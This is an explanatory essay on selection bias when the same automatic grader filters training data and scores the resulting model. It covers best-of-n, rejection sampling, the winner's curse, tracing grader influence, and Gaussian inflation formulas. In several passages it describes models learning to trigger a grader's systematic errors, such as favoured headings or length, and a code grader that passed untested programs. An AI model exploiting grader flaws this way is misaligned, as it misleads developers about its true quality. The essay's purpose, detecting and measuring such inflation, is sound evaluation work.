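# Selection bias when the same grader filters the training data and scores the trained model

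## Why a score from the grader that chose the training data is biased

Selection bias is the error that enters a measurement when the rule for choosing the data is connected to the quantity under study. It arises in language model training when developers use an automatic grader to pick the best-scoring examples from a large pool of model outputs, train a model on them, and then use the same grader, or one much like it, to score the new model. That final score mixes real improvement with the grader's own mistakes, and developers can't separate the two from the score alone.

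Even a small pipeline can produce this bias. Suppose a developer takes a few thousand prompts and samples 16 answers to each from a language model. Judge A, a second language model instructed to rate answers from 1 to 10, scores them all. The developer keeps the top-scoring answer to each prompt and fine-tunes the original model (trains it further) on those answers. Judge A then scores the new model's answers to prompts that weren't used in training. The original model averaged 6.0 and the new one averages 7.0, so the developer reports a gain of one point.

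### Graders, and training on what they pick

A grader here is anything that scores outputs automatically. A reward model is a network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model prompted to give a score or a verdict. Classifiers sort outputs into categories such as safe and unsafe. Metrics, which are standard in machine translation, compute a number, often by comparing the output with a reference text. A test suite runs a generated program and checks the results. For math problems, a grader can compare the final answer with a known one.

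Test-based graders also have bugs. Fetanat (2026) audited the code grader used in an earlier version of *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* and found that, on one benchmark, it never called the function containing the tests, so programs passed without being checked. Every defect found in the audit could only produce false positives (wrong outputs accepted as correct), so every affected score was too high.

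The simplest way to use a grader for selection is best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning also trains a model on the outputs that the grader accepted or ranked highest, as in the pipeline above. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it one of the most widely used methods of its kind and one of the least documented. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) uses a typical configuration, with 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts and fine-tuning on the response to each prompt that the reward model scored highest.

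Expert iteration repeats the cycle, sampling each round from the newly trained model. In one version, *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), sampling, ranking and fine-tuning alternate until the reward stops rising, so the reward model's score also determines when training ends.

The filter grader is the grader whose scores were used to select the model's training data. A held-out evaluator is a grader or human panel that had no part in producing, selecting or rewarding that data. In the example, judge A is the filter grader, and there is no held-out evaluator.

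### A score is quality plus error

Any score can be written as a sum:

score = true quality + grader error

True quality is what the grader is meant to measure. Nobody observes it directly, so researchers approximate it with human judgment or a stronger reference grader. Grader error is the score minus true quality, so it is positive when the grader overrates an output and negative when it underrates one.

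If all 16 answers to a prompt are equally good, their scores will still differ a little, and the winner will be the answer that judge A overrated most. In a real pool the answers also differ in quality, so an answer can win by being better, by being overrated, or both. Judge A's errors can average zero over the whole pool and still be positive, on average, among the winners. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) analyses the simplest case, where the error is noise unrelated to quality. In that case, selection favours quality and noise in proportion to how much each varies. A filter therefore picks up the most error when the candidates are close in quality and the grader's errors vary widely. An error that raises all 16 scores equally, for example because judge A overrates answers on one topic, doesn't affect which answer wins.

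A grader that tracks quality well on ordinary outputs is still open to this bias. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy example with three possible answers to a prompt. Two are common, at 49% each, with true quality 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has a true quality of 0.4, but a spurious feature earns it the highest reward. On a normal sample, this reward looks sound because it ranks the 0.9 answer above the 0.6 answer and the bad answer rarely appears.

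The paper uses the example to discuss reinforcement learning, but the results for best-of-n are also easy to calculate. Best-of-n selects the bad answer whenever it appears among the samples, which happens about 28% of the time with 16 samples and 73% with 64. With 16 samples, average quality still rises slightly, from 0.74 to 0.76, because the filter also removes nearly all the 0.6 answers. With 64, it drops to 0.54. The average reward rises as the number of samples increases.

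Grader error can be random or systematic, and the two kinds affect training very differently. Random error changes when the grader scores the same output again. For example, a judge that samples its verdicts may give an answer 7 the first time and 8 the next. Systematic error follows features of the output, of which length is the best-known example. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early paper on language-model judges, found that they tend to favour longer answers even when shorter ones are clearer or more accurate. The bias has persisted, and *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) found that post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, made short-story judges from two model families more sensitive to the length of a story and to the order in which two stories appeared.

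Order effects show that whether an error is random or systematic depends partly on the pipeline. A judge's preference for the first position acts as random error if the developer shuffles the order at every comparison, but it consistently favors the new model if that model's answer always comes first. A deterministic judge gives the same text the same score every time, so it has no random error by the definition above. Some of its errors still depend on accidental features of a single text, such as one odd phrase, and a model can learn very little from those.

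### What the reported gain contains

In an example of this pipeline with invented numbers, judge A gives the kept answers an average score of 7.5 the first time and 7.2 when the developer has it score them again. It gives the fine-tuned model 7.0 on new prompts. A human panel using the same scale gives the original model 6.0 and the fine-tuned model 6.4.

The real improvement is 0.4 points, which is worth having. The filter did find better answers and the model did learn from them.

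The 0.3 points that disappeared on the second scoring came from lucky errors in the scores of the selected data. A model cannot learn these errors, because they change from one scoring to the next and don't correspond to anything in the text that it could imitate. But they did let some answers into the training set that did not deserve a place. Lucky errors affect a headline figure mainly when someone reports the scores of the selected data, or when the evaluation also involves selection, as when a developer picks the best of ten training checkpoints by judge A's score and then reports that same score.

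The remaining 0.6 points come from systematic errors in the judge's scoring that the model has learned to trigger. Suppose judge A adds half a point to any answer with headings. Answers with headings are then selected from the 16 candidates more often than they should be, so headings are more common in the training set than in the original pool. The fine-tuned model learns to use headings, and judge A adds the half point to nearly every answer, although a reader might see no benefit. Inflation is the part of a score gain that doesn't reflect an improvement in true quality, which here is 0.6 of the reported 1.0 points.

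Real studies seldom separate the parts of this bias cleanly. In *Autorubric* (2026), one judge both rewarded a model during reinforcement learning and evaluated it afterwards, and the model's average score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. When a different judge scored freshly generated answers to the same prompts, the average rose from 0.772 to 0.795, a little over half as much. The difference could arise because the model learned the first judge's quirks, because the researchers chose a lucky checkpoint after looking at that judge's scores, or because 81 prompts leave room for sampling noise.

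### Why new prompts do not solve the problem

The developer in the example was right to test on new prompts. New prompts guard against memorised answers and also expose luck specific to one set of test items. This luck can be large. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) ran loops in which a model rewrites its own instructions and the system keeps a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of questions. The final score on that set exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

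Hu and Tang's tasks had known answers, so the error came from the choice of questions, and fresh questions revealed it. Fresh questions would not reveal Judge A's bias toward headings, because that bias isn't tied to particular questions. The fine-tuned model was trained on thousands of answers that Judge A selected, and on new prompts it reproduces what those answers had in common, including both better reasoning and headings. Judge A then overrates the new answers for the same reason it overrated the old ones. Adding more test prompts makes the estimate more precise but no closer to true quality.

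*Llama 2* (2023), the report on a family of chat models whose training included rejection sampling, acknowledges this risk. Meta's developers tracked each version's win rate against ChatGPT on 2,170 validation prompts, using their own reward models as the judge, and warned that this judge "may favor our model". When they used GPT-4 as the judge instead, the advantage was smaller, though the latest version still won more than 60% of the time. They had reason to hope that the bias was modest, because the reward models agreed fairly well with human ratings and a check against a more general reward model had shown no divergence so far. Still, both comparisons used held-out prompts, and the lead shrank only when the grader changed.

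*Judging the Judges* (2026) demonstrates the bias more cleanly because it kept the answers fixed. It trained several models by reinforcement learning, each with a different judge supplying the reward, and then used two graders to score the models' saved answers to HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions.

| Judge that rewarded the training | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash | Drop |
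|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.8 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 33.5 | 28.5 | 5.1 |

The three models score almost the same when GPT-4o-mini grades them. When GLM-5.3-Flash, a grader from an unrelated family, scores them, the two models trained with GPT judges fall well behind the third. GLM-5.3-Flash may simply be stricter, so the drop in each model's score matters more than the score itself. The model trained with GPT-4o as its judge drops the most, although GPT-4o is only related to the evaluator, GPT-4o-mini. This suggests that the two GPT graders have shared error, meaning they misjudge the same outputs in the same direction. The models were trained with reinforcement learning, so the sizes of these drops may not carry over to models trained on filtered data.

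The bias can also be small. Fetanat trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with five different reward designs and scored the same saved answers with five graders, including exact matching, symbolic checking and two language-model judges. Each score was the share of problems on which the grader accepted at least one of 32 answers. Gains were 28 to 33 percentage points under all five graders, and for any one trained model the estimates differed by at most 1.1 points. A mathematical answer is right or wrong, and its length and layout have little effect on the score when a grader checks it against a reference. Scores are inflated only when the grader makes systematic errors that the model can learn to trigger, and the number of such errors depends on the task as well as the grader.

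### Older and newer names for the effect

Economists call the part of the problem that comes from luck the winner's curse, and it is much older than language models. The bidders in an auction each estimate what the prize is worth, and the winner is likely to be the one who overestimated most. When companies bid for a contract, the lowest bidder wins and has probably underestimated the cost, as a reader of the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) recalls.

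*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) extends the idea to decisions in general. Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's simplest case, which *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces, the options are all equally good and the estimates contain independent noise. The expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of that noise with three options and 1.54 with ten. The blog post adds that the choice itself may be sensible, and that the mistake is to believe the estimate attached to it. The same holds for filtering, where a developer can be right to train on the examples judge A scores highest but still be wrong about how good they are.

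Regression to the mean describes the same effect in terms of a second measurement. When the winners are measured again, their scores fall, on average, toward those of the rest of the group, as the kept answers' score did when it went from 7.5 to 7.2.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, and this can involve more than luck. Gao and colleagues point out that if a grader's errors were only well-behaved independent noise, true quality would keep rising with the score, just more slowly. In their experiments, quality as measured by a stronger reference model rose and then fell as they optimised harder against the grader. Such noise doesn't explain the fall, and the most likely explanation is systematic error that a model can exploit. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) traces this failure through updating a model's weights,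 selecting among its outputs and revising its prompts. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning combines the first two.

Researchers in different fields have separately described the AI version of this bias, under different names. In machine translation, *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls it metric interference, which means using the same or related metrics to tune a system and to evaluate it. Filtering training data is one of the paper's two main cases. For chat models, *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that scores a model too highly because the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data. The judge can be related to that model even if nobody filtered the data. In search, *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) uses the term circularity for cases where the evaluation signal leaks into the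 system under test. The paper compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top ten from BM25, a standard ranking formula, and then evaluating BM25, which would get a perfect score whatever it retrieved.

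## Finding every point where a grader enters the pipeline

In the judge A example, one grader filters the data and gives the final score, and the developer knows this. Larger pipelines use several graders, and a technical report may mention them many pages apart. Before trusting a score, it is worth making a record of influence, which lists every model, person or program whose judgments shaped the trained model or its test.

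Each line of the record gives the stage, the grader's exact name and version, what it decided, and where that information comes from, such as a configuration file or a page of a report. A last column gives the grader's relation to the one behind the final score. A model with scores from several evaluators needs one such column for each. Seven questions cover most pipelines:

1. Who or what gives the final score? Start here, because every other line refers back to this one. Include whoever wrote or filtered the test questions.
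2. Who chose the training prompts? A reward model that drops prompts with low average scores shapes the data before it ranks any answers.
3. Who wrote the candidate outputs, and which model did training start from? An instruction-tuned starting model may already have learned from another model's outputs. Li and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by starting from pre-trained models without instruction tuning.
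4. Who accepted, ranked or rewarded the outputs? The answer is the filter grader, and there may be several.
5. Whose labels trained the filter grader, and which model did it start from?
6. Who chose the checkpoint, the number of training rounds and the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate)? A score that guides these choices can no longer serve as an untouched test.
7. Does best-of-n still run at deployment, and which grader picks the winner?

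Graders can filter the test as well as the training data. *DKL* (2026), which presents a method for teaching new knowledge to instruction-tuned models, used Llama 3.1 70B to rate each test question and its reference answer from 1 to 10. It dropped everything rated below 10, which cut one test set from 2,269 questions to 1,554. Llama 3.3 70B, a later model from the same family, then judged the answers to the remaining questions. The filter removed about 71% of the question-answer pairs that people had marked as ill-formed. But *DKL* compared the judge with human labels only on questions that had passed the filter, so the judge's measured reliability applies only to questions that the earlier Llama model had approved.

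### Direct and indirect interference

A grader can influence the outputs under evaluation in two ways, and Pombal and colleagues have a compact notation for them. They write an ordinary evaluation as

q̂ = M(x, h(x), r)

Here x is the input, h(x) is the model's output, r is a reference answer, and M is the metric that turns them into a score, q̂. Some metrics need only two of the three. When a metric has influenced the output, the formula becomes

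q̂ = M(x, h(x; M′), r)

M′, the metric that had the influence, can be M itself or another metric whose scores correlate with M's for reasons unrelated to quality.

Interference is direct when the metric picks the very outputs that the evaluation will score. Best-of-n at deployment is one case. Another is minimum Bayes risk decoding, a translation method that generates a pool of candidates and uses a metric to choose among them. Interference is indirect when the metric has changed the model's weights, θ:

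q̂ = M(x, h(x; θ(M)), r)

A grader can enter the pipeline through data, such as by filtering it, or through tuning, such as preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to distort scores more than indirect interference, and found that it did in their translation experiments.

A developer can stop direct interference by switching off the selection and scoring the model's first answer. Indirect interference stays in the weights even then, and removing it means training again on data selected without the metric.

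Some pipelines use a grader both to filter training data and to select answers at deployment. If the developer in the earlier example also deployed the fine-tuned model with best-of-4 under judge A, judge A's score for each answer would be inflated by the systematic errors the model had learned to trigger, plus any errors that helped that answer beat the other three. Evaluating the system with best-of-4 running is reasonable, since users will get those answers, but a grader other than judge A has to score them.

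### When two graders are related

A final evaluator with a different name from the filter grader may still make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues define three ways in which a model that writes training data, M_G, can be related to a judge, M_J:

- They are the same model (M_G ≡ M_J), so the preferences that shape its writing also shape its scores.
- One inherits from the other. A developer may have fine-tuned the judge from the generator's weights, or trained it on the generator's outputs. Inheritance can also run from the judge to the generator.
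- They belong to the same family, such as two versions or sizes of GPT, and share an architecture and much of their pretraining data.

The same terms apply to any two entries in the record, including a filter grader and a final judge. They identify links that could lead to shared errors, but they don't measure those errors.

A judge model's own training can also link it to other graders. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes a small, publicly downloadable judge model. Its developers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 577,000 examples from 16 public datasets, and used a reward model called ArmoRM to filter four of the largest. Selene Mini therefore inherits from Llama 3.1. It does not inherit from ArmoRM under the definition, because ArmoRM supplied neither weights nor text, but ArmoRM's preferences can still reach Selene Mini through the selection of training examples. A developer who filters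 training data with ArmoRM and evaluates with Selene Mini should mark the two graders as related.

Changing models to avoid one link between stages can create another. *C³PO* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle several kinds of media, uses Qwen3 models both to filter its test items and to judge the answers. This was meant to keep the biases of the model that generated the items out of the later stages, but it means the filter and the judge come from the same model family. Gemini-3-Flash also judged the answers of four models and agreed with the Qwen3 judge on 93% of decisions on average. That makes a large bias peculiar to Qwen3 less likely, although two judges can also agree because they make the same mistake.

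### Four common pipelines

The simplest case is expert iteration with an answer checker. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, write out its reasoning and an answer for each training question. A program kept the reasoning whenever the answer matched the key. When the model answered incorrectly, it received the correct answer as a hint and tried again, and the resulting training example omitted the hint. Each round of fine-tuning started from the original GPT-J, but the checker's earlier choices still affected later training data because the latest fine-tuned model wrote the next round's candidates.

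GPT-J and models fine-tuned from it generated the candidates, and the filter kept those whose answers matched the answer key. Accuracy against an answer key also gave the final score. The researchers trained until accuracy levelled off and reported the best results. The filter and the final evaluator are the same kind of grader, which matters little if true quality means getting the right answer but much more if it means sound reasoning. One of the datasets, CommonsenseQA, has five choices per question, so a blind guess passes the filter one time in five. A model that has seen the hint can pass with almost any reasoning that ends in the right letter. The final accuracy of 72.5% on that dataset doesn't show how often this happened, because it doesn't measure the reasoning either.

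Iterative preference training uses a learned reward model instead of an answer key. Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a report on a 111-billion-parameter model for business use, describes a loop in which the latest checkpoints generate answers and a reward model scores them. The developers turn the scores into preference pairs and fine-tuning examples, retrain the model, and repeat. Cohere trained the reward models for this loop on top of its most recent Command A checkpoints, so the model and its grader inherit from each other. Some of the same human preference data trained both. Each round needs its own line in the record, with the version of the reward model, because "the reward model" may refer to several related graders.

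In a synthetic-data pipeline, a language model writes the training examples and a judge throws out the bad ones. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) uses this design to teach agents to give their subagents only the files and tools they need. GLM-5.2 wrote the tasks and carried them out, producing 4,413 records of its work. The judge, which accepted 2,871 of them, was also GLM-5.2. The paper calls the judge independent, and it worked without the step-by-step instructions that had guided the model when it produced the records. GPT-6 Sol judged a random 100 of the records again and agreed with 91% of the verdicts.

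In this case, the link between writer and filter is a greater risk to the training data than to the final score. GLM-5.2 may have accepted work with faults it tends to miss, but the reported gains were measured using the predefined metrics of outside benchmarks. The filter also seems to have helped, since performance fell when the researchers replaced its choices with a random selection.

In *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) list a similar arrangement as a limitation. The models that wrote their data, the judges that filtered it and the model they fine-tuned all came from the Qwen3 family. They fixed 1,400 test instructions before any pipeline experiments began and computed the final score without a Qwen3 judge, using metrics that measure how closely an output matches a reference answer.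 A full record would also name the model that wrote the reference answers, since outputs that resemble those answers score higher.

Their pipeline also attaches a permanent note to each sample, identifying its source passage. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, none of the major libraries for curating synthetic data does this. A developer who adds such a note could also store the names and versions of the generator and judge in it, which would automatically produce much of the record of influence.

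Pretraining filters are harder to trace because the grader scores web pages instead of model outputs. Developers keep the documents that a quality classifier scores highest, then later test the trained model on benchmarks. The classifier and the benchmarks can be linked in at least two ways, even though they look unrelated.

Developers may have used benchmarks to choose the classifier. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compares filters by training a 1-billion-parameter model on the data each one keeps and ordering the models by average rank across a set of benchmarks. This is a sensible way to choose a filter, but if a developer adopts the winner and then reports the same benchmarks for a larger model, the record should show that those benchmarks also helped select the data.

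The classifier's own training data can also resemble the test. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, examined DCLM, a widely used classifier trained to distinguish ordinary web text from synthetic instructions and popular posts on Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum. Benchmark questions have a similar question-and-answer form, and DCLM ranks them highly. If a benchmark question has leaked onto the web, keeping only the top 5% of documents makes it about 20 times as common in the training data. The trained model is then more likely to have memorised the answer and to be marked correct against the answer key. A classifier that the Gaperon team built with a broader idea of quality did not noticeably favour benchmark questions.

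How much of this an outsider can reconstruct depends on what the developer publishes. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and evaluation code for their Olmo 3 models. Their report, *Olmo 3*, also describes where evaluation guided development. They built a set of benchmarks for making decisions about the base model, used evaluations to choose final checkpoints after one training stage, and tried several learning rates in post-training. Most lines in a record for Olmo 3 can therefore cite a file or a page.

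### A filled-in record for Command A

Cohere's report discloses less, but enough for a useful record. Cohere trained a reward model "for use in online preference learning, evaluation, and data filtering". Reward models choose the best answers from several specialised models for the multilingual data, and the best generated question-answer pairs for long documents. In the last phase of training, called polishing, the reward model picks the best of four answers for fine-tuning. Cohere also uses its scores to build preference pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, and removes prompts with a low average reward.

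Cohere's reward model filters even data that has objective checks. For code, unit tests decide which of two answers is better, but Cohere discards the pair if the reward model scores the failing answer higher. An ensemble of other reward models, which Cohere's report doesn't name, relabelled about 4 million of the reward model's own training samples. Labels for another 350,000 or so came from several sources, including human preferences.

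The published results don't list this reward model as an evaluator, so "evaluation" in Cohere's description probably means internal tests during development. The final scores come from benchmark scripts, panels of language-model judges, and human annotators who compared answers to about 800 prompts without knowing which model wrote each answer. The benchmark scripts are the easiest to trust on this point because most check answers against a key or run tests.

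The two preference scores have more complicated histories. Cohere continued polishing until human preference stopped improving, and after each phase it used a pool of language-model judges to measure the model's win rate against GPT-4o. The judges compared answers to the English part of mArenaHard, a set of difficult user questions that also appears in the final results. For the human evaluation, annotators wrote most of the prompts and an older Cohere model, Command R+ Refresh, filtered them. Cohere also combined its specialised models by averaging their weights, and it used 500 evaluation metrics to help decide the final mixture.

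The table compares each influence with the two preference scores.

| Stage | Grader or source | Link to human win rate | Link to win rate from language-model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | Annotators and Command R+ Refresh (human test); Chatbot Arena users (mArenaHard) | Related | Independent |
| Candidate answers | Annotators, Command A checkpoints, specialised models | Related | Undisclosed |
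| Ranking and filtering | Reward model | Related | Undisclosed |
| Correctness of code | Unit tests | Independent | Independent |
| Reward model's labels | Annotators and other reward models | Related | Undisclosed |
| Mixture of specialised models | 500 evaluation metrics | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Progress checks during polishing | Human ratings and language-model judges | Same grader | Same grader |
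| Selection at deployment | None mentioned | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

The human win rate is still the better evidence, even though the human column has more known links. Human preference is close to what the score is meant to measure, so a model that learned from human preferences should do well on it. But annotators who work for the same company, possibly under similar guidelines, may share tastes that its customers lack. Cohere says that annotators particularly liked how Command A handled requests for a certain format or style, but it doesn't say whether the people who supplied the training preferences also took part in the final evaluation.

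The gaps in the other column are typical. As Li and colleagues point out, most language models come without any disclosure of their training data. An entry with no known lineage should read "undisclosed", because a blank cell looks like an oversight, and it should note what was checked and when. Anyone deciding how far to trust the score should treat that grader as related. An entry should read "independent" only if there is positive evidence, such as published training data or a test suite that people wrote without using the model. Two language models from different companies rarely meet that standard, because either may have trained on text that the other wrote. If a search finds no connection between them, the entry can read "no known link". For the judges in Command A's mArenaHard results, the entry could read: "Language-model judges, names and versions undisclosed; technical report checked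 December 2026; treat as related to the reward model."

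## Calculating the inflation from best-of-n selection

A record of influence shows where a grader entered a pipeline, but not how many points its errors added to the score. For best-of-n selection, the simplest kind of filter, a developer can estimate that inflation from three numbers: how many candidates compete for each prompt, how much they differ in quality, and how widely the grader's errors vary among them. The estimate applies to the answers the filter keeps, and a model trained on those answers may pick up only part of their inflation.

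### The Gaussian case

For each candidate answer to a prompt, write

S = Q + E

where S is the grader's score, Q is true quality and E is grader error. Assume that Q and E both follow normal (Gaussian) distributions, and that they are independent, so the quality of an answer gives no clue to how far the grader will overrate it. The variances of independent quantities add up:

var(S) = var(Q) + var(E)

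These variances describe the spread among answers to the same prompt, so an error that all the candidates share adds nothing to var(E).

The grader keeps the highest of n scores. Let m_n be the average value of the largest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores have standard deviation sd(S), so the winner's score exceeds the pool's average by

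measured gain = m_n × sd(S)

How good is an answer with such a score? Under these assumptions, an answer that scores x points above average is, on average, x × var(Q)/var(S) points better than average. Putting the winner's margin in place of x gives

true gain = m_n × var(Q) / sd(S)

The rest of the margin is error:

inflation = m_n × var(E) / sd(S)

Dividing the inflation by the measured gain gives var(E)/var(S), which doesn't depend on n. Choosing from 4 candidates instead of 256 reduces the inflation in points, but it remains the same percentage of the measured gain.

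Suppose quality and error vary equally, with sd(Q) = sd(E) = 1. Then sd(S) is the square root of 2, or 1.41. With 16 candidates, the measured gain is 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50 points, and the true gain is half of that, 1.25 points.

| Candidates per prompt (n) | m_n | Measured gain | True gain | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
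| 256 | 2.83 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

For other values of n, the blog post *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an integral that a computer can evaluate:

m_n = n ∫ x Φ(x)^(n−1) φ(x) dx

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability of a draw below x. Averaging the largest of n random draws over a few thousand simulations works just as well. The common shortcut √(2 ln n) is accurate only for large n. Hu and Tang point out that it gives 1.67 for four candidates, when the correct value is 1.03.

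The true-gain formula is known in genetics as the breeder's equation, which predicts how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring. Hu and Tang tested a version of it on loops in which a model rewrites its own instructions. They picked the rewrite in each batch of four that scored best on a small set of questions, then measured how much of its lead over the batch remained on other questions. The Gaussian prediction of the remaining fraction was off by 0.064 on average. It was too high where a few rewrites were catastrophically bad, and using the actual distribution of effects cut the average error to 0.034. The scoring errors in this test came from the choice of questions, so the test supports the arithmetic but doesn't show that a judge's preferences are Gaussian.

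### Getting the error share from accuracy

Since nobody observes Q directly, var(E) has to come from somewhere else. One usable source is pairwise accuracy, the rate at which a grader picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives the link in the Gaussian model, where r is the correlation between score and quality:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

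When the grader's error is independent of quality, the squared correlation between score and quality, r², is var(Q)/var(S). The share of the score gain that doesn't reflect better quality is therefore 1 − r². This share is 50% for a grader with 75% accuracy, as in the table, about 90% at 60% accuracy, and about 10% at 90% accuracy.

The grader's accuracy has to be measured on pairs like those the filter will compare, meaning answers from the same model to the same prompt. Mistakes in the reference labels can also change the result a lot. Human annotators typically agree on only 60 to 75% of pairs, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023). If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, a grader that is right 80% of the time will match 65% of them. Its unbacked share is 35%, but treating the 65% as its accuracy would give 79%.

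The true gain also equals r × m_n × sd(Q). A perfect grader would achieve m_n × sd(Q), so r is the fraction of the possible improvement that a real grader captures. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares this prediction with the results of a real judge whose scores correlated with quality at 0.27 within prompts. The judge captured 21% of the possible gain instead of the predicted 27%. Its scores were coarse, with a tie rate of 67%, and the filter can't use scores to choose between tied answers. Judge A, which rates answers from 1 to 10, would probably have the same problem.

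A larger pool is a poor substitute for a better grader. In the Gaussian model, *Predict the Reward, Not the World* calculates that a grader with 61.5% accuracy needs 907 candidates to match what a grader with 79.4% accuracy achieves with 8. The weaker grader's scores would also be far more inflated.

These calculations assume numerical scores on the same scale as quality. If a judge compresses the scale, so that an answer two points better scores only one point higher, its errors depend on quality. The true-gain formula then needs the covariance of Q and S in place of var(Q). Graders that only accept or reject, such as test suites, need a separate calculation based on their false positives.

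### What a second grader would show

Now let a second grader score the winners. Its score is S₂ = Q + E₂, where E₂ is also independent of quality but has correlation ρ with the first grader's error, E. Selection on S raises the second grader's average score by

second grader's gain = m_n × (var(Q) + ρ × sd(E) × sd(E₂)) / sd(S)

If ρ is zero, the second term vanishes and the second grader measures the true gain. With ρ = 0.5, 16 candidates and all the spreads equal to 1, it measures 1.77 × 1.5 / 1.41 = 1.87 points, which is less than the filter grader's 2.50 but well above the true gain of 1.25. The second grader is biased, even though it had no part in the selection, because it overrates some of the same answers as the filter grader. A developer who took 1.87 as the true gain would have corrected only half of the inflation.

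In general, the second grader leaves a fraction ρ × sd(E₂)/sd(E) of the inflation in place, so the spread of its errors matters as well as the correlation. If its errors were spread twice as widely, with the same correlation of 0.5, the full 2.50 points of inflation would remain. This effect is easy to underestimate when choosing a small, cheap model as an independent check.

The correlation between two graders' scores isn't enough to determine ρ. In the example with equal spreads, the two graders' scores correlate at 0.75 across the pool, partly because both graders recognise good answers and partly because of their shared error. Two graders with no shared error could agree just as closely if the candidates differed more in quality.

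The same formula applies when the original grader rescores the winners. The second score has the same systematic error but a new random error, so ρ is the systematic share of var(E). If half of the error variance is random, ρ is 0.5 and rescoring gives 1.87 again. If the grader is deterministic, ρ is 1 and rescoring gives the original 2.50.

Rescoring measures the random error's share of var(S), which equals the percentage of the measured gain that disappears. In the judge A example, the kept answers averaged 7.5 at first and 7.2 when judge A scored them again. If the original model also averaged 6.0 on the training prompts, the gain shrank from 1.5 points to 1.2, so random error accounts for 20% of the score variance among candidates. The other 80% is some mixture of quality and systematic error, which rescoring by judge A cannot separate.

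Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, show how to rescore without wasting data. If a judge has already scored every candidate three times, their method picks each winner by the average of two scores and evaluates it with the third. It then rotates the roles of the three scores and averages the results. When the scores are independent, this gives an unbiased estimate of the judge's average score for winners chosen by a filter that uses two scores per candidate. Shah and Li prove that no method can get an unbiased estimate from the existing three scores for a filter that uses all three. One fresh score of each winner makes an unbiased estimate possible.

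Their analysis of scores with a persistent error implies that when developers average several scores before filtering, the filter improves but rescoring becomes a weaker test of it. If half of the error variance is random, averaging four scores per candidate raises the true gain with 16 candidates from 1.25 to 1.39 points. But the error that remains after averaging is mostly systematic, so a fresh score shares 80% of it, compared with 50% without averaging.

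Averaging different judges has a similar limit. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calculates how much a jury of judges overrates the top model on a leaderboard of 20 equally good models. With one judge, the overstatement is 2.09 units on the paper's log-odds scale. Ten judges with unrelated tastes reduce it to 0.66. If their tastes correlate at 0.9, ten judges reduce it only to 1.07, and adding more such judges could not bring it below 0.89. The same calculation applies to a jury that filters answers, because averaging the judges does not remove the error they share.

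### Every value of n from one pool

A developer can measure how inflation grows with n using a single pool of N samples per prompt, which gives exact averages for every n up to N. Gao and colleagues computed their curves this way, using an estimator from the 2021 WebGPT paper.

Sort the N answers by the filter grader's score, from lowest to highest. The answer at rank i wins a group of n answers only if the other n − 1 all rank below it. There are C(i − 1, n − 1) such groups, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Dividing by the total number of groups gives the answer's weight:

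weight of rank i = C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

The weighted average of the filter grader's scores is the expected best-of-n score. Applying the same weights to another evaluator's scores, or to human ratings, gives the expected score or rating of the samples the filter grader selects.

In an invented example, judge A scores four answers to one prompt 5, 6, 7 and 9, and a human panel scores the same answers 5, 7, 8 and 6.

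| n | Weights, lowest to highest rank | Judge A's average | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 6.75 | 6.50 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 7.83 | 6.83 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 8.50 | 6.50 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 9.00 | 6.00 |
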